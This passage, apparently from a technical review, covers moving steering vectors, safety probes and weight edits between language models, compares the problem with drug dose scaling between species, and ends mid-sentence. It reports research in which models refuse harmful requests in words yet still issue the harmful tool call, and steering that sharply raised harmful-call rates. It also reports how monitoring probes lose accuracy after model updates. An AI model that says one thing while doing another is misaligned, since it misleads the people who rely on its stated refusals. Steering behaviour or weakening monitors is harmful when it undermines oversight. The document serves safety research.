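# Transferring safety interventions between language models of different sizes and families

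## What is being transferred, and what differs between two models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, using weights set during training. Since about 2023, researchers have changed how models behave by editing the activations or weights directly. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations can make a model refuse more often or flatter less, and a small classifier can use the activations to flag requests for help with a cyberattack.

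Researchers usually build such an intervention on one model, the source model. They then want to use it on another, the receiver model, which may be larger, newer or made by a different company.

Many models can act through tools. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the software around it queries a database, publishes a page or changes a setting. A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still issue, in the same response, the tool call that carries it out. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that governs how often this happens. They found one in each of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, then transferred these directions to larger models in the same families, with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

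### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes it through a stack of layers, whose number is the model's depth. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update at layer ℓ as two steps:

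h̃ = h_ℓ + Attn(h_ℓ, for this token and all earlier ones)

h_(ℓ+1) = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a vector a researcher adds at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 30, along with its effects on the outputs of the layers in between.

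These two equations leave out normalisation. In the usual design, described in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), attention and the MLP each receive a rescaled copy of the stream, but the stream itself is not rescaled. The common rescaling method today, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

The stream is the sum of everything the earlier layers produced, and it gets longer from layer to layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. This length matters little to the next layer, which receives only a rescaled copy. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), what a layer computes depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length.

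The effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the stream. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, but adding it to a stream of length 500 turns the stream by only about half a degree. The stream need not grow with depth, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the stream as it accumulates, to keep its size roughly constant from layer to layer.

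### Steering vectors, probes and weight edits

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv, with v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation on examples that show a trait, μ₋ is the average on examples that lack it, and α is the steering strength, or dose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces this form to two steps. Turner and colleagues (2023) took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged over many such pairs. Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to refusal.

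Bonás and colleagues use a close variant of the difference of means. They sample four responses to each request, compute the fraction z that contain a harmful call, and average the activations with weights z − z̄, where z̄ is the mean fraction. If every fraction were 0 or 1, this would be the ordinary difference of means times a constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the resulting vector at a strength of 4, in units of the spread of the model's own activations along the vector. This lowered the share of responses with a harmful call from 69.5% to 42.8% on prompts without a safety instruction. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by 2.5 percentage points.

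A probe changes nothing. It computes a score from the activations,

score = w·h + b,

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The appeal is price. The model has to compute h anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe, and their best designs matched a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

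In general, w and v are different vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, start from the textbook formula for the best linear classifier, w ∝ Σ⁻¹v, where Σ measures how much examples of the same class vary among themselves. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns w away from directions that are noisy for reasons unrelated to the trait, which helps detection but also means that w no longer points along the line between the two averages.

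A weight edit is a lasting change, W ← W + ΔW, to one or more of the model's weight matrices. A popular form, LoRA, restricts ΔW to a product BA of two thin matrices, which leaves few parameters to train and makes the edit small enough to share as a file. Anyone who runs the edited weights gets the new behaviour without extra code.

### Why transfer is worth having

Some interventions are expensive to develop. *VERS* (2026) derives its steering direction using networks that describe a model's activations in words and rebuild the activations from the description. Training these networks is expensive even for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and *VERS* gives this as the reason for trying to reuse the direction on larger Qwen3 models.

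Another difficulty is that a difference of means needs many bad examples, and a model with good safety training produces very few. When Bonás and colleagues sampled 2,560 responses from Qwen3.5-9B to choose a layer, only two contained a harmful call, and both came from the same group of related requests. Llama-3.1-8B produced 1,715 such responses under the same conditions. A worse-behaved source can therefore supply the contrast that a better-behaved receiver lacks. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) presents the extreme case, a method that gives the receiver a direction without any examples of the trait from the receiver itself.

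Developers also replace and update their models every few months, and existing probes and steering vectors may not work on each new release.

All of this still requires access to the receiver. Bonás and colleagues ran about two thousand harmless inputs through each pair of models to relate their activations, then tested the translated vector at a range of strengths on the receiver. They also needed labelled harmful calls from the receiver to train and test the probes they used to pick its layer, though not to compute the translated vector itself.

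### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers use "transfer" to mean three different things. A researcher can transfer the method by running the same recipe on the receiver's own activations, which copies no numbers from the source and produces a native vector. A researcher can also transfer the vector itself, either by copying it or by passing it through an alignment map, a function fitted to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same texts. The result is a translated vector. Finally, a researcher can transfer the strength by using the α that worked on the source on the receiver.

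Each of these can succeed or fail without the others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies one recipe to several models to make their written reasoning reflect what drove the answer. The vectors derived in Gemma-3 12B changed behaviour, but those derived in Qwen-3.5 9B had no effect on behaviour, even though they agreed moderately well with one another.

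The method can also work in a model when a vector transferred from another model does not. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on two language-steering tasks, Bulgarian–English and Czech–English, where the unsteered model scored zero. The model's native vectors raised accuracy to 31% and 42%, while vectors translated from the 9-billion-parameter version raised it to 1% and 2%.

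Strength is the easiest of the three to overlook, because most experiments re-tune it for each model without much comment. The translated direction in *VERS* works on receiving models with up to 235 billion parameters, but its strength was tuned separately for each one, so the result doesn't show whether strength transfers too. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports reused and re-tuned strengths as separate settings. Equivalent strengths can differ widely between models. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a strength of α = 60 in a Qwen model and α = 2 in a Llama model moved the activations by the same fraction of their length and had the same qualitative effect.

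### The native vector as yardstick

A translated vector should be compared with a new vector derived in the receiver, since deriving one is the practical alternative to translating. Comparing it with the unsteered receiver shows only whether it has any effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) scores the receiver 0 without steering and 1 with its own vectors. A vector from another model is scored on the same scale, and falls below 0 if it does damage.

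*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found native vectors strongest in most settings and treats them as an apparent upper limit, which looks too strong as a general rule. Bonás and colleagues also tested how far steering could raise the rate of harmful calls. In Qwen3.5-27B, the translated vector raised it by 76 percentage points and the native one by 0.9. The shortage of bad examples described above probably weakened the native vector. The native vector also ran at half the strength (4 versus 8), which may explain part of the gap.

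Their results for Ministral-3-14B separate the two explanations better. When each vector was used at the strength chosen for it, the translated vector cut harmful calls by 7.7 points and the native vector cut them by 2.8. At the translated vector's strength, the native vector cut them by 10.5 points. The ranking depends on the strengths used, so a claim that a translated vector works better or worse than a native one means little without both strengths.

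### What differs between two models

The most obvious obstacle is a difference in width. The residual stream has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, so the sum h + αv is undefined when v is copied from one model to the other. A probe's weights w and any weight edit that reads from or writes to the stream have the same dimension mismatch.

Equal width is not enough either, because the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. Rotating every stream vector by a matrix Q and adjusting the weights on either side to match leaves the model's output exactly the same, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) gives an example in which coordinate 17 in one model is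 minus coordinate 203 in another, though both compute the same function.

Sweeney tested this by shuffling the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, flipping some of their signs, and changing the weights to compensate. A LoRA edit for classifying film reviews scored 94.5% on the original model. Copied unchanged into the shuffled model, it scored 62.2%, not far above the unedited model's 52.5%. Applying the same shuffle and flips to the edit raised its score to 94.4%.

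Whether this matters in practice depends on the models' ancestry. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, mostly leaves coordinates in place. Sweeney found that 96% of them stayed in place between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and an edit copied directly from the mathematics version raised the base model from 54.9% to 84.4%. In the other direction, the gain was only 2.4 points. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width but come from separate training runs, and using one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's is worse than guessing a constant (R² = −0.97). A fitted linear map does much better (R² = 0.47), so the two models share structure, but not coordinate by coordinate.

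A difference in depth doesn't change the vector, but it leaves unclear which layer of the second model to apply it to. Layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has no obvious counterpart among the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter version. Proportional depth is a poor guide. Bonás and colleagues chose each layer by how well a probe worked there, and the chosen layer moved from 81% to 98% of the model's depth between the Llama models, but from 62% to 50% between the Ministral models.

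Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can make it harder to build an alignment map, though they do not affect the vector itself. The map needs activations from both models at the same place in the same text, and two tokenizers may cut that text differently. The Qwen3 models in *VERS* share a tokenizer, so their activations are simple to pair. Sadeghi and Becker work across three model families and compare the models at the last token of each text.

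Differences in training data and safety training are harder to handle, because the receiving model may have no matching direction. In the model-stitching experiments, translated vectors worked better for languages that are common in web text, which suggests that both models need to have learned a concept well for its vector to transfer well.

Safety training can change a direction even when the coordinates stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes trained on two models and re-tested them after routine updates to the models. The probes lost a large amount of accuracy in 2% of tests after the weights were stored at lower precision, and in 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present but its direction had shifted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes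 Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which developers trained models against a harmfulness probe while repeatedly refitting the probe. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, the point at which the old and new directions no longer overlap. Copying a direction between closely related models is therefore possible, but the copy needs to be checked.

Activation size is the only difference on the list that affects just how strongly an intervention must be applied. It is a mild problem for probes, since the signal lies almost entirely in the direction of the activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that a probe for truthful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 81.6% on raw activations, 81.1% on activations rescaled to length one, and 53.8% on length alone. The alarm threshold still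 has to be reset, because probe scores grow with the activations.

For steering, the differences between models are large. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, added unscaled difference-of-means vectors to Qwen3 models of several sizes. The length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. The gap between families is much larger. Sadeghi and Becker put the average variance of an activation coordinate, within one class of examples, at about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. A push of one unit is therefore ten standard deviations in the Llama model but less than a sixtieth of one in Gemma, so a steering strength copied from Llama to Gemma without rescaling would be too weak by a factor of 600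 to 800.

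## How do pharmacologists scale a dose from one species to another?

Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they take a drug from rats to people, since an amount that suits one body can be useless or dangerous in another. Their usual starting point is allometric scaling, which relates a biological quantity Y to body mass M by a power law:

Y = aM^b

In the equation Y = aM^b, the constant a differs from one quantity Y to the next, and the exponent b sets how fast Y grows with body mass M. An animal ten times heavier has ten times as much of Y if b = 1, but only 5.6 times as much if b = 0.75. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log a + b log M, a straight line with slope b, so researchers can estimate b by measuring animals of very different sizes.

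*Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, a review of drug modelling, gives typical exponents of about 0.75 for clearance (the volume of blood the body clears of a drug each hour) and about 1 for the volume the drug spreads through. Half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, is proportional to volume divided by clearance, so its exponent is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and larger animals take longer to remove a drug.

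The dose per kilogram usually falls as body mass rises. To keep a drug at a steady concentration, each dose has to replace what the body has cleared. If clearance grows with body mass M as M^b, the total dose also grows as M^b and the dose per kilogram as M^(b−1), which shrinks with mass whenever b is below 1. With b = 0.75, a 60 kg person needs about 22% of the dose per kilogram that a 150 g rat needs.

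### The dispute over the exponent

The oldest candidate for the exponent b is 2/3. Animals of the same shape have a surface area proportional to M^(2/3), and if body heat escapes through the surface, metabolic rate should follow the same rule. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces this "surface law" to 1839. According to *Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Pediatric Drug Development*, Max Kleiber proposed 3/4 in the 1930s, based on 13 mammal species weighing 0.15 to 679 kg. A later theory derived the same exponent from the geometry of branching networks, and 3/4 became the default for drug clearance.

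The evidence for the 3/4 exponent is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* retested the classic data sets, including Kleiber's own, and could not reject an exponent of 2/3 for birds or for mammals up to 10 kg. Larger mammals departed from 2/3, perhaps because their bodies have a different shape, but the paper found no compelling evidence for 3/4 or for any simple law. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) describes the debate as still open. It discusses the possibility that the exponent changes with body mass, and it considers a single power law for all of biology too reductive.

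Exponents for drugs and other chemicals are not settled either. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* cites estimates from 0.42 to 0.97. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of human dose prediction, reports that even for a single drug, the estimate can change significantly with the species and doses researchers study.

### The FDA's conversion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a standard method for choosing the first human dose of a new drug in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). The guidance is not binding, but the FDA still listed it as final in August 2026.

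The recipe starts from the no-effect level, the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with untreated animals. Suppose this is 50 mg/kg in rats. The FDA assumes that doses are equivalent when they are equal per square metre of body surface, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2/3. A standard rat weighs 0.15 kg and has a surface of 0.025 m², so it carries 6 kg per square metre. A standard person weighs 60 kg and has a surface of 1.62 m², or 37 kg per square metre. The conversion is then:

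50 mg/kg × 6 kg/m² = 300 mg/m²

300 mg/m² ÷ 37 kg/m² ≈ 8.1 mg/kg

The result is called the human-equivalent dose. The person weighs 400 times as much as the rat but has only 65 times the surface area, so the total dose rises 65-fold, from 7.5 mg to about 490 mg. Dividing the human-equivalent dose by a safety factor of 10 gives a maximum starting dose of about 0.8 mg/kg, or 49 mg for a 60 kg person. When researchers have tested several species, the FDA's default is to use the species with the lowest human-equivalent dose.

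The FDA acknowledges that an exponent of 0.75 fits the maximum tolerated doses of cancer drugs better than 2/3 does. The agency kept 2/3 partly because it gives lower, safer starting doses. Switching to 0.75 would raise doses converted from mice by a factor of 1.88 and doses converted from dogs by a factor of 1.17. The exponent matters most when the species differ greatly in size, and even for mice the change is small compared with the safety factor.

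The value of 10 is a historical convention. It allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and for harms that animals cannot report, such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor when harm rises steeply with dose, is irreversible or comes without warning signs, or when the drug acts on a target that nobody has tested in people.

### Exposure and response

A dose's effect depends on exposure (how much of the drug reaches its target, and for how long) and response (what the target does once the drug is there). Body-size rules deal mainly with exposure, because they describe how bodies dilute and remove drugs. Body mass gives little information about how many receptors (the molecules a drug binds to) a cell has or how the cell reacts when the drug binds. The FDA's method relies on the safety factor to cover such differences.

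Allometric scaling works well when species differ mainly in exposure and remove the drug in much the same way. *Beyond Body Weight* gives the example of theophylline, which the liver breaks down mainly with one enzyme and which varies only modestly between species. *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers* explains that scaling is less reliable when one species has its own route for removing the drug.

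Body surface area can also be the wrong measure of size. For drugs injected into a compartment they barely leave, such as the eye, the FDA recommends scaling by the compartment's volume. For injected proteins heavier than 100,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), it recommends the same dose per kilogram in every species.

### The elephant and the LSD

In 1962 Louis Jolyon West, Chester Pierce and Warren Thomas injected an elephant called Tusko with 297 mg of LSD, about 0.1 mg/kg. They hoped to induce musth, a periodic state of aggression in male elephants. Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* (2002) quotes their report in *Science*. Tusko collapsed after five minutes and went into continuous seizures. About 20 minutes after the LSD, the researchers began injecting 2,800 mg of promazine, an antipsychotic, and they later gave an unspecified amount of pentobarbital, a sedative. Tusko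 died 1 hour and 40 minutes after the LSD injection.

The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen later used the case to illustrate faulty scaling. According to Healthcare Economist's *How much LSD should you give an elephant?* (2020), scaling by weight from a 2.6 kg cat given 0.1 mg/kg leads to the 297 mg that Tusko received, while scaling by metabolic rate from the same cat gives 80 mg. Erowid adds estimates that start from a human dose.

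| Starting point | Scaled by | Dose for the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Body weight | 297 mg |
| Cat | Metabolic rate | 80 mg |
| Human | Body weight | 9 mg |
| Human | Metabolic rate | 3.9 mg |
| Human | Brain size | 0.64 mg |

The choice of source species mattered more than the choice of scaling rule. Starting from the human dose instead of the cat dose cuts the result by a factor of 20 or more, compared with a factor of two to four for scaling by metabolic rate instead of weight. A dose of 0.003 mg/kg, about a thirtieth of the cat dose, has clear effects in people, and the 3/4 rule predicts only about a twofold difference between the two species.

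Besides the problem with the arithmetic, West and colleagues made an assumption about response. They wrote that they expected elephants to be substantially resistant to drugs that act on the nervous system, and therefore to react little to this dose. They tested that assumption by starting with a very large dose.

It is still uncertain whether the LSD killed Tusko. West and colleagues concluded that elephants are highly sensitive to it, as the Oklahoma Gazette reports, but in *LSD-induced effects in elephants*, Siegel (1984) gave two other elephants doses of 0.003 to 0.10 mg/kg, the highest of which roughly matches Tusko's, and both survived. The main alternative explanation is promazine, because drugs of this type can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The Tusko experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used one animal, three drugs and no control. The choice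 of dose was reckless whichever drug was responsible, but the death is weak evidence about how sensitive elephants are to LSD.

### The TGN1412 trial

The second failure is much better documented. TGN1412 was an antibody intended to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, through CD28, a receptor on their surface. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for at least four weeks (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Levels of some cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, rose moderately in the treated monkeys, but they showed no symptoms.

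Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca reconstructed the calculation of TGN1412's starting dose in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Scaling the monkey dose by body surface area gave a human-equivalent dose of 16 mg/kg, and the tenfold safety factor reduced this to 1.6 mg/kg. At about 150,000 daltons, TGN1412 was also heavy enough for the FDA's exception for large proteins, which would have allowed 5 mg/kg. The developers chose 0.1 mg/kg, which was 500 times below the no-effect level in monkeys and far below what the FDA's method allowed.

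On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug and two received a placebo, with the infusions ten minutes apart. The doctors who took over the men's care described what happened next in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). All six men given the drug developed a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, starting with headaches and muscle pain. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury, kidney failure and abnormal blood clotting. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days, but all six survived.

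Giving the infusions so close together made the harm worse. The sixth man received the drug at 9:00, an hour after the first, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The earliest headaches began 50 minutes after infusion, so there was almost no time to notice a reaction and stop. An immunologist consulted before the trial had foreseen a possible cytokine reaction but rated the risk as low.

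### Why 500 times less was still too much

A dose can be tiny compared with what monkeys tolerate and still be large for its target in people. The fraction of receptors that a drug occupies is approximately

occupancy = C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of the receptors. This is the simplest case of the Hill equation, a standard formula for dose-response curves. Sims divided a 7 mg dose by 2.5 litres of blood plasma to get a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar, about ten times K (1.88 nanomolar). The drug would therefore have occupied about 90% of the CD28 receptors. On the same assumptions, another tenfold cut in the dose would still have left somewhat under half of them occupied. A later laboratory measurement, in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, put the figure at roughly 45% to 80% for the dose the men received,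 which is still high for a drug that activates immune cells.

The drug also bound to the monkeys' receptors, so poor binding does not explain why the monkeys stayed well. Some critics had suggested that monkey and human CD28 receptors differ where the antibody attaches. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the receptor was identical to the human version in the 25 monkeys whose gene was checked. Monkey and human T cells also bound similar amounts of TGN1412, but the monkey cells lacked the calcium signal that the antibody triggers in human T cells.

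Later work found a likely reason, which is that a group of experienced T cells that release cytokines quickly carries CD28 in people but not in the test species. This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design, argues that researchers underestimated the role of the receptors that bind an antibody's tail.

Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger of the antibody TGN1412. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that human white blood cells released large amounts of cytokines when exposed to the antibody fixed to a surface. The Royal Statistical Society concluded that crude scaling between species may be inadequate for biological drugs and called for human-cell tests to help set the dose.

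### Starting from the smallest active dose

After the trial, attention shifted from the highest dose that seems safe to the lowest dose expected to have any effect, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Sims estimated it for TGN1412 in two ways. Limiting receptor occupancy to 10% gives a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. Laboratory tests in which a closely related mouse antibody made human T cells multiply give about 0.003 mg/kg. These doses are 30 to 100 times lower than the one the volunteers received. The lower estimate is 50,000 times below the no-effect level in monkeys, a gap too large to close with any plausible change to the exponent.

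The FDA's 2005 guidance had already suggested comparing the starting dose with the dose at which the drug becomes active, and noted that for antibodies the active dose may be a better warning of harm. Sims proposed calculating the starting dose from both the toxicity data and the lowest dose that has an effect.

The minimum-effect method has no simple formula, and it requires researchers to understand how the drug works and to have relevant data from human cells. Occupying 90% of receptors may be acceptable for a drug that blocks them, for example, but Sims suggested less than 10% for one that activates CD28. A low starting dose also only delays the risk, since later doses have to enter the active range. An expert group set up by the British government therefore recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting before treating anyone else, as CORDIS's *Experts call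 for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports.

### Two questions for language models

The distinction between exposure and response applies to steering too. The same nominal strength often produces different internal changes in two models, as the earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma showed, but researchers can measure the change directly and rescale the strength. Steering at one layer is closer to injecting a drug into the eye than to swallowing a pill, so the size of the activations at that layer is probably a better basis for scaling than the size of the whole model.

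Researchers cannot tell from rescaling whether the same internal change will produce the same behaviour in two models. Monkey and human T cells bound similar amounts of TGN1412 but reacted very differently, and two language models could also react differently to equal pushes along matching directions. Researchers can find out only by measuring the receiving model's behaviour.

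## In what units should steering strength be measured?

To rescale a steering strength for a new model, researchers have to hold some quantity constant, and papers differ on which one. They can measure strength as a coefficient, a fraction of the residual stream's norm, an angle, or a change in the output. Matching two models on one of these measures usually leaves them mismatched on the others.

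| Unit | What stays equal between models | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the raw difference of means | The share of the gap between the two averages | The push's length, and its size relative to the stream |
| Coefficient on a unit-length vector | The push's length | The length of the stream |
| Fraction of the stream's norm (its length) | The push's size relative to the stream | The angle turned, and how later layers react |
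| Standard deviations along the vector | How unusual the steered activation is in that direction | The push's size relative to the stream |
| Angle of rotation | How far the stream turns | The stream's length, and how later layers react |
| Change in the output distribution | The disturbance to predictions on chosen prompts | Which predictions change, and effects on longer texts |

The choice among the first four units matters only when a steering strength is transferred to another layer or model, because within one layer of one model each unit converts into the others by a constant factor.

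### Coefficients

A steering coefficient multiplies a vector whose length can vary greatly between models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports peak steering-vector lengths of over 10,000 in a Gemma-3 model, about 1,150 in a Qwen-3 model and under 25 in a Llama-3.2 model.

Scaling every steering vector to length one removes that problem, but the norm of the residual stream still differs between models. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports an average norm of 9.4 at the steered layer in Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering Gemma required a range of coefficients roughly ten times wider than steering the other models in the study.

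*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. It attributes the gap mainly to a difference in how the two sets of vectors were scaled, but its formula already divides each vector by its length, so scaling does not explain the gap. The difference in stream length is a likelier cause.

A coefficient copied between models can produce a false negative. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) took a coefficient that steers Qwen3-8B and applied it to Gemma-3-4B, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. When the paper instead set the steering strength to 0.55 of the typical gap between clinical categories in Gemma's activations, 118 answers changed.

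Coefficients can also help create a false trend. Wu and colleagues first steered Qwen3 models with raw vectors, using the same coefficient and relative depth for every model, and scored the probability of the first target token. Larger models seemed easier to steer. Correcting any one of the units, the scoring, or the choice of layer and strength made the trend disappear.

### Why relative size matters

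The size of the stream matters because each block normalises its input. In symbols, RMSNorm is

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h),

where g is the learned gain and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Write the stream as its length r times a unit vector ĥ, and add α units along a unit vector v̂:

h + αv̂ = r(ĥ + (α/r)v̂)

The normalisation cancels the leading factor r, so the next block's input depends on α only through α/r, the size of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's norm.

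Suppose a steering vector of length α = 10 is added at right angles to the residual stream. In a model whose residual stream has norm 20, this turns the stream by arctan(10/20) = 26.6°. In a second model, where the norm is 100, it turns the stream by only 5.7°, and α would have to be 50 to produce the same angle as in the first.

For pushes at right angles, the fraction and the angle are two ways of writing the same quantity. They come apart when the stream already points partly along the vector or against it. If η is the fraction and c is the cosine of the angle between h and v, the stream turns by an angle θ with

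cos θ = (1 + ηc) / √(1 + 2ηc + η²).

With η = 0.5, the stream turns by 30° if c = −0.5, by 26.6° if c = 0 and by 19.1° if c = 0.5. The same η therefore turns the stream less on text that already shows the trait.

### Fractions of the norm

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines η as the length of the added vector divided by the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector separately for each token, so that its length is the same fraction of every activation's norm.

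The average norm depends on which tokens are included. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a mean norm of 1,577 over prompt tokens in Qwen3-1.7B but about 840 over the tokens it generated. A push of 1,000 is 63% of the first figure and 119% of the second. A paper that reports only a "fraction of the norm" therefore omits an important detail, which is the set of tokens it averaged over.

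Raj's results suggest that η reflects an intervention's real effect on a model. Across 56 interventions in four models, a larger η tended to accompany a larger loss in the ability to predict ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). The correlation with lost accuracy on school mathematics problems was weaker, at 0.57.

Steering two models at the same fraction of the norm still does not give equal effects. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad found that the best strength for making text more formal was 0.055 of the norm in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.197 in Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.284, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 57% to zero, while Llama's fell from 58% to 36%. This is a small study with one vector per model and trait, but larger studies have had similar results. *VERS* scales its steering strength by the receiving model's norm and still had to tune the remaining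 factor for each model.

### Angles

Some methods rotate activations instead of adding a vector to them. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates them within a fixed plane and measures steering strength by the angle of rotation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares rotation methods by angle but still measures additive steering by its coefficient.

In principle, a rotation does not change the stream's length. But *Selective Steering* (2026) shows that the efficient implementation of Angular Steering can change it, even when the angle is set to zero. Two runs at the same nominal angle may therefore also differ in length.

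The length also matters somewhat. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that the angle governs the intended change in meaning, but that holding the length constant at high strength can make the text much worse. In one strong setting, letting the stream grow by 20% gave the most fluent text. One possible reason length matters, even though normalisation discards it, is that later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised stream, so a longer stream is harder for them to turn.

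Two pushes that change the stream's angle and length by the same amount can still have different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared a push against three learned features at once with pushes in random directions, choosing strengths that matched the changes in length and angle. Pushing against the learned features caused 7 of 72 responses to fill up with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions.

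### Standard deviations and natural gaps

Another approach is to measure steering strength in units of the spread of the model's unsteered activations along the steering vector, as Bonás and colleagues do.

A push's size in standard deviations along the vector can give a very different picture from its size relative to the norm. In a stream of norm 100, a push of 10 units is 10% of the norm. If activations along the vector have a standard deviation of 2 units, that push is five standard deviations and produces activations the model rarely reaches. If the standard deviation is 10 units, the same push is one standard deviation, which is within the model's ordinary variation.

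*Rule vs. Consequence* uses standard deviations only as a safety check. At the strongest setting in Qwen, 94.2% of the stream's coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. The check is weak because a push of 60 units spread evenly over several thousand coordinates moves each one by only about one unit. The activation could look normal in nearly every coordinate and still be extreme along the steering vector.

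Steering strength can also be measured in units of the gap between the two class averages. A raw difference-of-means vector uses this unit automatically, since a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by exactly that gap. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a fear direction, defends this choice. The model's residual stream had norms of 244 to 391 and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, so a push of one full norm would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. This is a good reason not to push by a full norm, but the norm could still serve as the unit, since a push of about 0.14 of the norm would match that of the raw vector.

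The choice between the gap and the norm as a unit matters only when the gap is a different fraction of the norm in each model, as it was in the Qwen3 series. Wu and colleagues treat the norm as the correct unit there, but their experiment does not settle the question, because under a stricter measure of success neither raw nor rescaled strengths showed a significant trend with model size.

### Effect on the output

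The last option is to measure what the push does to the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unsteered distribution p over next tokens and the steered distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. *SteerCheck* (2026) averages it over prompts unrelated to the trait, then searches for the coefficient at which each vector produces the same average. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead derives a strength from a limit on the divergence.

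For a small coefficient c, the divergence is approximately

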